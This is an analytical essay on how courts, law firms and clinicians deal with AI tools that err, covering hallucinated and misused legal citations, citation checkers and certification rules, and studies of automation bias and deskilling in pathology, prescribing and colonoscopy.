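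Even if fewer filings cited invented cases, some would still cite real authorities for points they do not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counts 2,203 matters in the database, of which 933, or 42%, involved this error. It is harder to notice than an invented case, so the database probably misses more instances of it. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the database does not show what share of all filings contain such material.

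It can also be unclear whether AI was responsible. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases came from. A commercial tracker still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The court did not need to decide whether AI was used, because lawyers must verify their citations either way. It referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

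### What a citation checker does

A citation checker first searches a brief for text in the form of a citation, such as "678 F. Supp. 3d 443", which means page 443 of volume 678 in a series of federal court reports. It then looks up each citation in a database of decisions. Hicks describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find.

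A more thorough program then compares the case name in the brief with the name in the database. This check would have caught the error in a Pennsylvania brief that cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the reference number of a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Next, the program checks that any words the brief quotes appear in the decision, on the cited page. Finally, a citator, a tool usually sold with paid research subscriptions, shows whether a later court has overturned the decision.

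A citation can pass every one of these checks and still mislead the court. Suppose a lawyer argues that judges must punish anyone who files an invented case, even after an honest mistake, and cites:

*Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023) ("A fake opinion is not 'existing law'").

The case exists, its name matches the reference, and the quoted words are on page 461. A citator would not flag it, because appeals courts have since repeated those words with approval. But the decision does not establish that an honest mistake is enough for sanctions. Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers after finding bad faith, and the quoted sentence explains only why an invented case cannot support a legal argument. The lawyer would have to read more of the decision to learn this.

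*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should focus on this relationship between a claim and its authority, including the court, the date and the stage of the case. Language models can attempt this check because they can read both the brief and the decision. Liu and colleagues tested several models on 1,300 excerpts, most from real appeal briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5 with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors, including 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because the page information was hard to obtain.

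The system also raised many false alarms. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 55.0%, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. If the F1 score and the share of errors caught were calculated over the same citations, only about 41% of the flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. A careful lawyer's brief would contain a much smaller share of errors, so an even smaller share of the flags would be right. Lawyers could start dismissing the flags, as doctors dismiss drug alerts. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well do better.

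A model asked to match a decision to an argument may pick one even if none fits, a related weakness that Demir tested using 5,314 passages from court opinions. Each passage contained a citation with its holding (the point the cited case decided) removed, and models had to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 passages, the list did not contain it and the right answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages.

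Four newer models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30% to 61%. The most cautious of the four also answered "none" for 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list. Many of the models were inexpensive, and the ordinary ones ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current models would probably do better. Accepting an answer only when models of both kinds gave the same one halved the best ordinary model's wrong citations. That trade-off is worthwhile for a law firm, because an unnecessary "none" adds a few minutes of research, while a wrong citation may end up in front of a judge.

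### How often research tools are wrong

The best-known test of specialist legal tools is now mainly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 questions to AI research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Some vendors had marketed such products as free of hallucinations. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, counting false statements and false claims that a source supported a point. They could search real decisions before answering, which made invented cases less likely but did not ensure that they interpreted the decisions correctly.

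General chatbots have improved unevenly. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of the free ChatGPT, released between late 2023 and late 2025. About 25% of citations from the earliest versions were invented or carried the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one error at the 1.23% rate and an 87% chance at the 6.57% rate.

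Lawyers make mistakes without AI too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 research questions. According to figures on Xira, the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, averaged 71% for accuracy, while ChatGPT averaged 80% and the specialist products averaged between 79% and 81%. A firm that banned these tools might therefore eliminate invented cases but give clients more wrong answers.

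But the comparison probably makes the industry look better than it is, because vendors with poor results have the most reason to keep them private. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that important vendors did not take part, and that at least one major vendor took part but then kept its results private.

Writing a brief also involves more than answering research questions. Hicks describes newer research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator can catch the last of these errors, but no citation checker can catch the other two, because they can occur even when every citation is accurate.

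### When a tool appears to have checked already

Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings cited non-existent authorities. Brinsa recounts in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer who used the AI platform said she had believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. It was not connected. If her account is accurate, she knew that citations needed checking and thought the software had done it.

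Accurate claims about a tool can also mislead. A vendor that advertises "verified citations" may mean only that every cited case exists, but a busy lawyer may take it to mean that every case supports the argument. One public defender interviewed for the study *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants about temporary insanity in Missouri. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, but they misdescribed those cases. The defender discovered this by reading the cases, a step that a "verified" label may seem to make unnecessary.

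Suppose 10% of a tool's citations are wrong, and lawyers check 90% of its citations and catch every error in the ones they check. One citation in 100 then reaches the court with an error. Suppose a better tool gets only 2% wrong, but because of its label lawyers check only 30% of its citations. Then 1.4 in 100 reach the court with an error. The better tool reduces errors in court only if lawyers check more than half of its citations.

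The State Farm lawyer's explanation is weak evidence that this happens, because a lawyer in trouble has reason to blame the software. A fair test would be to give two groups of lawyers the same research memo containing several misused cases, label the citations "verified" for only one group, and record which decisions each lawyer opened. In the meantime, vendors could reduce the risk with a more precise label, such as "case found, quotation matches, support for your argument not checked".

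### Firms with rules already in place

The lawyer in Will's Delaware case almost certainly knew the risks. Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He was leading a pilot of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to help draft and condense arguments in a brief. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

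In January 2026 the opposing lawyers reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day Rollo's side filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. The brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that people who run companies nearly always share the companies' financial interests. Will found no such statement in the decision, which concerned the use of company money for personal benefit.

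Removing the quotation marks made the brief more likely to pass an automated check but no more truthful. A program can compare quoted words with the decision, but without the marks it has no quotation to test. The change may not have been a deliberate attempt to avoid the check. Someone who sees the problem as a list of faulty quotations will fix only the quotations, just as a doctor may satisfy an alert without reconsidering the order.

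Will ordered the firm to explain its AI policies, how it had communicated them, and why it should not share responsibility. In November she fined Rollo $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Other courts have gone further. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes one that made both the lawyers and their firms pay the opponent's costs of finding the fabricated citations and seeking sanctions.

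In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy court for a similar failure, a motion containing AI hallucinations that the opposing firm had found. Its letter stated that it had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" for AI but that the people who prepared the motion had not followed them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. The firm's standard review also missed the errors, as Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports. The two cases show that a firm's written policy is not evidence that anyone checked a particular brief, though policies may still prevent errors that never become public.

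Having more lawyers sign a filing does not guarantee that any of them checks it, either. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five of one side's lawyers had broken the rules by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority. Each may have assumed that one of the others had read the cases. The court set sanctions according to each lawyer's role and released one from further sanctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute. The leniency is understandable, but a local lawyer's signature protects the court very little if the lawyer had no time to read the filing.

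### Guidance, certificates and blocked tools

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It advises lawyers to understand a tool's limits, to get clients' informed consent before entering confidential information into certain tools, and to supervise how their staff use AI. How much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task. Output from a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with the tool.

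That is sensible in principle, but experience can mislead lawyers who rarely read the cited cases, because they will never notice most of the misused ones. The opinion is also only advice, and lawyers do not have to record that they have followed it. Proposals in California and Texas are firmer. The State Bar of California would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to Demir. The Texas proposal would add a requirement that whoever signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lawyer could make that representation without checking, whereas California's wording makes checking itself the duty.

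Some judges require a separate certificate about the use of AI in a filing. The Delaware Superior Court's order in *Lillard v. Offit Kurman, P.A.* (2025) calls for a sworn statement that names the AI platform, identifies the sections it helped to write, and confirms that a human has reviewed them. The statement must also verify that each citation is correct and that the case supports the point it is cited for, which covers misused real cases as well as invented ones. But the lawyer's signature on the filing already certifies much of this, and a lawyer who signs a filing without reading it can sign the certificate the same way.

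In *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that a man representing himself had filed a motion that cited invented authority and treated a real case about whether to dismiss a lawsuit as if it concerned the exchange of evidence. According to the law firm Morris James, he had inaccurately claimed to have checked his authorities. The court rejected the motion for good and ordered him to certify human review of any AI-written text in future filings, a remedy that again relied on his word after his earlier claim had proved inaccurate.

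A certificate can still help by reminding people of the duty just before they file, showing opponents which sections to read first, and making a later lie easier to prove. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake, without disclosing that they came from an AI platform. A certification order would have forced him to disclose this at the start or swear to something false.

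Courts can come closer to requiring the check itself by asking for something that is hard to supply without doing it. In 2024, a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard any case cited without the exact page, as Liu and colleagues mention. Finding the page normally means opening the decision and locating the passage. A court could also ask for the passage itself, which would let a clerk or an opponent check the point in a minute. AI can fill in page numbers and passages too, but software can check them against the decision, unlike a statement that somebody was careful.

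A firm can instead block AI tools it has not approved. This hard stop suits the duty of confidentiality better than the duty of candour. Brinsa also reports that a Justice Department lawyer uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, against the department's policy. Two of the documents were under a court's protective order, and others contained employees' personal information, some of it medical. The department detected one of the uploads, but only after the document had left its control. A block could have prevented the uploads without anyone having to assess a legal argument.

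However, blocking a tool does not make anyone read the cases they cite. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Many firms would approve Westlaw. Staff can also get around a block by using their own phones. A block would probably not have stopped Rollo either, because a firm has to exempt people testing a new tool.

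### Checks run by the court

A court could check citations itself when it receives a filing. Free Law Project's service can already look up every citation in a brief at once. The court's filing system could send the lawyer a list of the cases it did not find and ask for copies. This would require no promise from the lawyer and would catch most invented cases before a judge or an opponent spent time on them. It would also help people without lawyers, who often have no access to commercial databases and may not know that AI can invent a case.

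Refusing a filing because the database lacks a cited decision would be a mistake. Suppose the database lacks 1% of genuine decisions, perhaps because they are new or unpublished. A brief with 30 genuine citations would then have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. If the deadline is that evening, someone could lose the right to appeal because of a gap in the database. A soft stop avoids this, because the lawyer can file on time and send the missing decision the next day.

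A court check could also create false assurance. The citation to *Perconti* would pass, as would the one to *Mata* in the example. If judges and clerks began to assume that someone had verified any filing that passed, they might read the cited cases less closely than they do now. The notice should therefore state only that the cited cases exist.

Court decisions cover only lawyers whose errors somebody noticed, so they do not show how many lawyers read every case they cite, or whether a certificate changes that number. A court planning to require certificates could learn something about this at modest cost by running a checker silently on all filings for six months before the change and six months after, ideally with the same check in a similar court that made no change. To identify real cases that were misused, lawyers from outside the court would have to read a random sample of citations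 from both periods, without knowing which filings carried a certificate.

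## What relying on the tools does to attention and skill

A lawyer whose research tool labels its citations "verified" may skip reading a case and miss an error in the brief. After several years of relying on the tool, the same lawyer may also be worse at reading cases. The lapse of attention can happen on the first day with the tool and end as soon as the lawyer starts checking again, but a lost skill has to be relearned. Critics often treat the two as one problem.

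Colonoscopy illustrates the difference between automation bias and deskilling. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can draw a box on the video around anything that resembles a polyp. A doctor who removes harmless tissue because the software drew a box around it, or overlooks a polyp because no box appeared, is showing automation bias. If a doctor who has used the software for a year finds fewer polyps on a day without it, that would suggest deskilling.

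| Effect | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | How often people who would have been right go wrong after seeing incorrect advice |
| Missing what the tool did not flag | The share of problems people miss when the tool is silent, compared with people who have no tool |
| Losing an ability | Results without the tool, before and after a period of using it, compared with colleagues who never had it |

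### Following wrong advice

Laboratories need to know how much of a tissue sample is tumour, because some DNA tests are unreliable if fewer than 25% of the cells are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate this percentage in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the help of software whose estimates were very accurate for about half the images and often well off for the rest.

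When participants had no time limit, the software reduced their mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But the laboratory cares about which side of the 25% line an estimate falls on, and on that question harmful switches slightly outnumbered helpful ones. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), participants followed the software from the correct side to the wrong one, while in 29 others it moved them from the wrong side to the correct one.

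The 7% figure is rough. It understates how susceptible participants were to wrong advice, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the software was right. But some of the 7% may not be due to the software, since experts sometimes classify the same image differently when they judge it twice, and no group repeated the task without the software.

On average, participants moved about halfway from their own estimate to the software's, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An expert who had correctly estimated 20% and then saw 40% would end up at about 30%, and the laboratory might run a test that the sample could not support. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are. But participants also moved towards the software's poorer estimates, though not as far.

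For half the images, participants had only ten seconds. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but when they occurred, the mean error rose from 19 points to 28. More experienced participants relied on the software less.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a tool. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

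A language model can also give reasons for its advice, which may make its errors more persuasive. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a model's recommendations, and planted errors in three of the recommendations for half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI. No group worked without the model, so the trial did not show whether doctors with bad advice do worse than doctors with none.

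Patients have received unnecessary treatment because of wrong advice from machines much simpler than language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in the treatment of infections, cites a study of heart tracings that machines had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

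### Missing what the software does not flag

When software misses a problem, the user sees no alert about it to question. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave nine simulated patients to each of 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was plainly dangerous for that patient. For three patients the software did no checking, and the students knew this. For three it flagged the dangerous drug. For the other three it failed to flag it and warned against a safe one.

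| Software | Cases in which students missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal. But students caught about half of the dangerous drugs when they knew no software was checking their work, and fewer than a quarter when they thought software was checking it. The experimenters had told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always consult the built-in drug reference.

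The experiment probably overstates the effect of a missing alert alone, because the missing alert always came with a false one. Students who removed the safe drug may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. To separate the two effects, researchers would need cases in which the software flags nothing.

Even so, the figures do not support removing the software. If students always behaved this way, the software would have to leave more than about 59% of dangerous drugs unflagged before they missed more with it than without it. If it left 20% unflagged, they would miss about 22% overall, compared with 49% without it. But about 70% of the drugs they missed would be ones the software had not flagged, so an institution could be much safer on average and still be badly placed to notice where its software is weak.

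Hospital doctors may respond differently from the students, who went ahead despite a correct alert in only 8% of cases. In many hospitals, doctors override more than nine in ten alerts. Alerts therefore help less on a real ward than they did in the experiment. But the harm done when the software fails to give an alert may not fall as much, because a doctor who clicks through every alert unread could still be reassured when none appears.

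### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

Scientific American cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

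The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

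A fall of that size would matter to patients, but it is uncertain whether the software caused it. All the clinics used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggests that doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have been no busier than before, although the kinds of patients they saw may have changed.

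The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Nobody has a good explanation for why software would affect women's skills more. A simpler possibility is that a few doctors had an unusually good autumn and then returned to their normal level. The clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which fits this explanation, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

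A change in attention is a more plausible explanation than disuse for whatever did happen. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to draw a box may also search less actively on days without it. If so, the habit might disappear quickly once the software has gone. Disuse is a poor explanation because these experts had decades of practice and still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to find polyps in three months.

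The detection rate with the software was also lower than the rate before its introduction, at 25.3% compared with 28.4%, although the difference was within the margin of error. If doctors had lost skill but the software had made up for it, the rate should not have fallen. Either the doctors searched less carefully whether or not the software was on, or their new patients had fewer adenomas.

### What other colonoscopy studies found

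A Norwegian trial followed doctors past the point where the Polish study stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors who worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

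| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's rate differed significantly from where it had started. The inexperienced doctors' rate was higher, at 36.3%, but nearly all of the increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest starting rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

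This evidence is reassuring but limited. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came, on average, about 17 months after their first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did so few examinations that the trial could also have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors' results barely changed when they got the software, so they may never have relied on it, and a tool people don't rely on is unlikely to weaken their skills.

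The Polish and Norwegian results are also compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the tool is removed. If so, it would be a problem for clinics that use the software only on some days or in some rooms, as many do when they introduce new equipment.

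Some research suggests that doctors learn from using the software. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal, though doctors might improve over three years for many reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

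A tool probably teaches when it gives feedback on a judgment the user has already made. A trainee who searches a stretch of bowel and then sees a box around something he or she missed learns what to look for, while one who waits for the box does not. The software allows both, and none of these studies recorded which the trainees did.

### Good advice that nobody opens

Professionals also ignore tools that could help them. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a system that uses several language models to advise emergency doctors. For four weeks, one of two parallel units in a busy hospital had access to it. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

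Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 39% chance after four hours and 14% after eight. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so it is unclear whether doctors lost much by skipping the advice.

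This seems to contradict the pathology experiment, in which people under time pressure relied more on the software, but both groups may have done whatever was quickest. The pathologists already had the software's estimate in front of them and could quickly move towards it, while the emergency doctors had to open a separate program and could save time by not doing so. If so, tired professionals will over-rely on advice that appears automatically and neglect advice they have to ask for. A hospital that responds to low use by putting the advice on every screen may therefore replace neglect with over-reliance.

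### Which remedies work

Making a tool more accurate reduces errors, but Lyell and colleagues note that people become worse at noticing a tool's failures as those failures become rarer. Whether patients end up better off depends on the size of each effect. If a tool's misses fall from 10% of problems to 2%, and users catch a tenth of those misses instead of half, the share of problems missed by both still falls from 5% to 1.8%, though most of the tool's remaining misses now go unnoticed.

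Warnings and training have done little to stop people from relying too much on software. Researchers have tried letting users experience the tool's failures, teaching them about automation bias and prompting them to verify its output, but Lyell and colleagues report little success with any of these. Some people look up information that would show the software is wrong, then follow the software anyway. Lyell's students relied on it too much despite a clear warning and a reference book one click away, as did the Pakistani doctors despite taking a course.

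Making people decide before they see the advice seems more promising, because it gives them a view of their own to compare with the software's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the software less often, whether it was right or wrong. The procedure made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. It therefore helps if users are usually right when they disagree with the software, and does harm if the software is usually right.

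Deciding first does not prevent omissions either. Doctors using a prescribing system already choose a drug before the software checks it, and they may choose less carefully because they expect the check. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected computer support.

Another approach is to tell users when the tool is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI system's performance. Showing how the system had done on similar earlier cases improved decisions, especially when the system was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy, the most common method in practice, did not improve them.

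This makes sense, because learning that the system was "right in 5 of 11 similar patients" gives a doctor a reason to treat this patient differently from the next, which an overall accuracy of 92% doesn't. But the hospital needs to have followed up enough earlier patients to know when the system was right, and somebody has to define "similar". Unusual patients will have the fewest similar cases, though they are the ones for whom the doctor most needs the information. The result also needs to be confirmed with doctors who are treating patients, since they may stop reading the note, just as they stop reading alerts.

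The usual proposal for countering lost skill is regular work without the tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a published reply to the Polish study, recommends scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the software off, but cites no trial of this. The Polish doctors were in effect already doing this, since they worked without the software on nearly half of their examinations, and their detection rate still fell. Frequent unaided work therefore did not prevent deskilling, unless the fall had another cause, in which case the study gives no reason to think the doctors needed the practice.

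A trial could settle much of this. Clinics could randomly assign doctors to use the software always, on all but one day a week, or never, and then test everyone without it every six months on the same recorded examinations. Recordings would remove the differences between patients that make the Polish result hard to interpret, although watching a video does not test how well a doctor handles the camera.

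### Whether lost skill matters if the tool is better

van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of skill is harmless. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps might examine the folds of the bowel more thoroughly, or think harder about which growths to remove. They compare this to calculators and autopilots.

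Doctors can find more polyps with the software even if relying on it weakens their unaided skill. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software and 39.5% with it. Suppose that relying on it reduced their unaided rate by six points, the size of the Polish fall, to 25.9%. They would still find more polyps overall than before if the software was available for more than 44% of examinations. If it was available for 99%, they would find a polyp in about 39.4% of examinations. On these figures, a clinic that refused the software to protect its doctors' skills would find fewer polyps.

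But the argument depends on the tool being better than the doctor was before using it, and most comparisons do not test that. In Poland, after the software was introduced, doctors detected adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so it appeared to help. However, they had detected adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced, a higher rate than they later achieved with it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit if doctors in the comparison group had become worse from using it on other days. An institution can guard against this by measuring unaided performance before it installs a tool.

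Outages are the most familiar exception, but they may be the easiest to manage. A clinic can postpone routine colonoscopies for a day, but a hospital has to keep prescribing during an outage. Its doctors therefore need to be able to check for the most dangerous interactions and doses themselves, or reach a pharmacist who can.

Unusual cases are harder because they come without warning. The detection rate in the Polish study left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can also turn into cancer. In another reply to the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors who look for the software's markings instead of for polyps will miss lesions that the software does not detect. Budzyń and his co-authors agree that the loss could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this. If the loss is greatest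 for the lesions that the tool detects least well, an average over all polyps will understate it.

The ability to notice when the tool is wrong may fade first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If other professional work is similar, a doctor might still be able to remove a polyp or write a prescription but become worse at recognising when the software is wrong.

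Calculators are a poor comparison here because they almost never get a sum wrong, so their users don't need to supervise them. Institutions keep professionals beside medical and legal tools partly because those tools make mistakes, and they ask the professional to sign for the result. A doctor who can no longer judge the case without the software can still sign and be blamed for an error, but the signature adds no check on the software's output.

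Not everyone has to keep every skill, however. Testing a tool properly requires people who can judge cases without it, such as pharmacists who review alerts blind or doctors who reread a sample of insurance denials. An institution could pay a small group to do this work regularly and rotate staff through it, which would maintain the skill and keep testing the tool. Everyone else would need enough skill to spot a case that looks wrong and send it to that group. This is cheaper than keeping a whole profession's skills up, but the institution has to start while it still employs people who learned the work without the tool.
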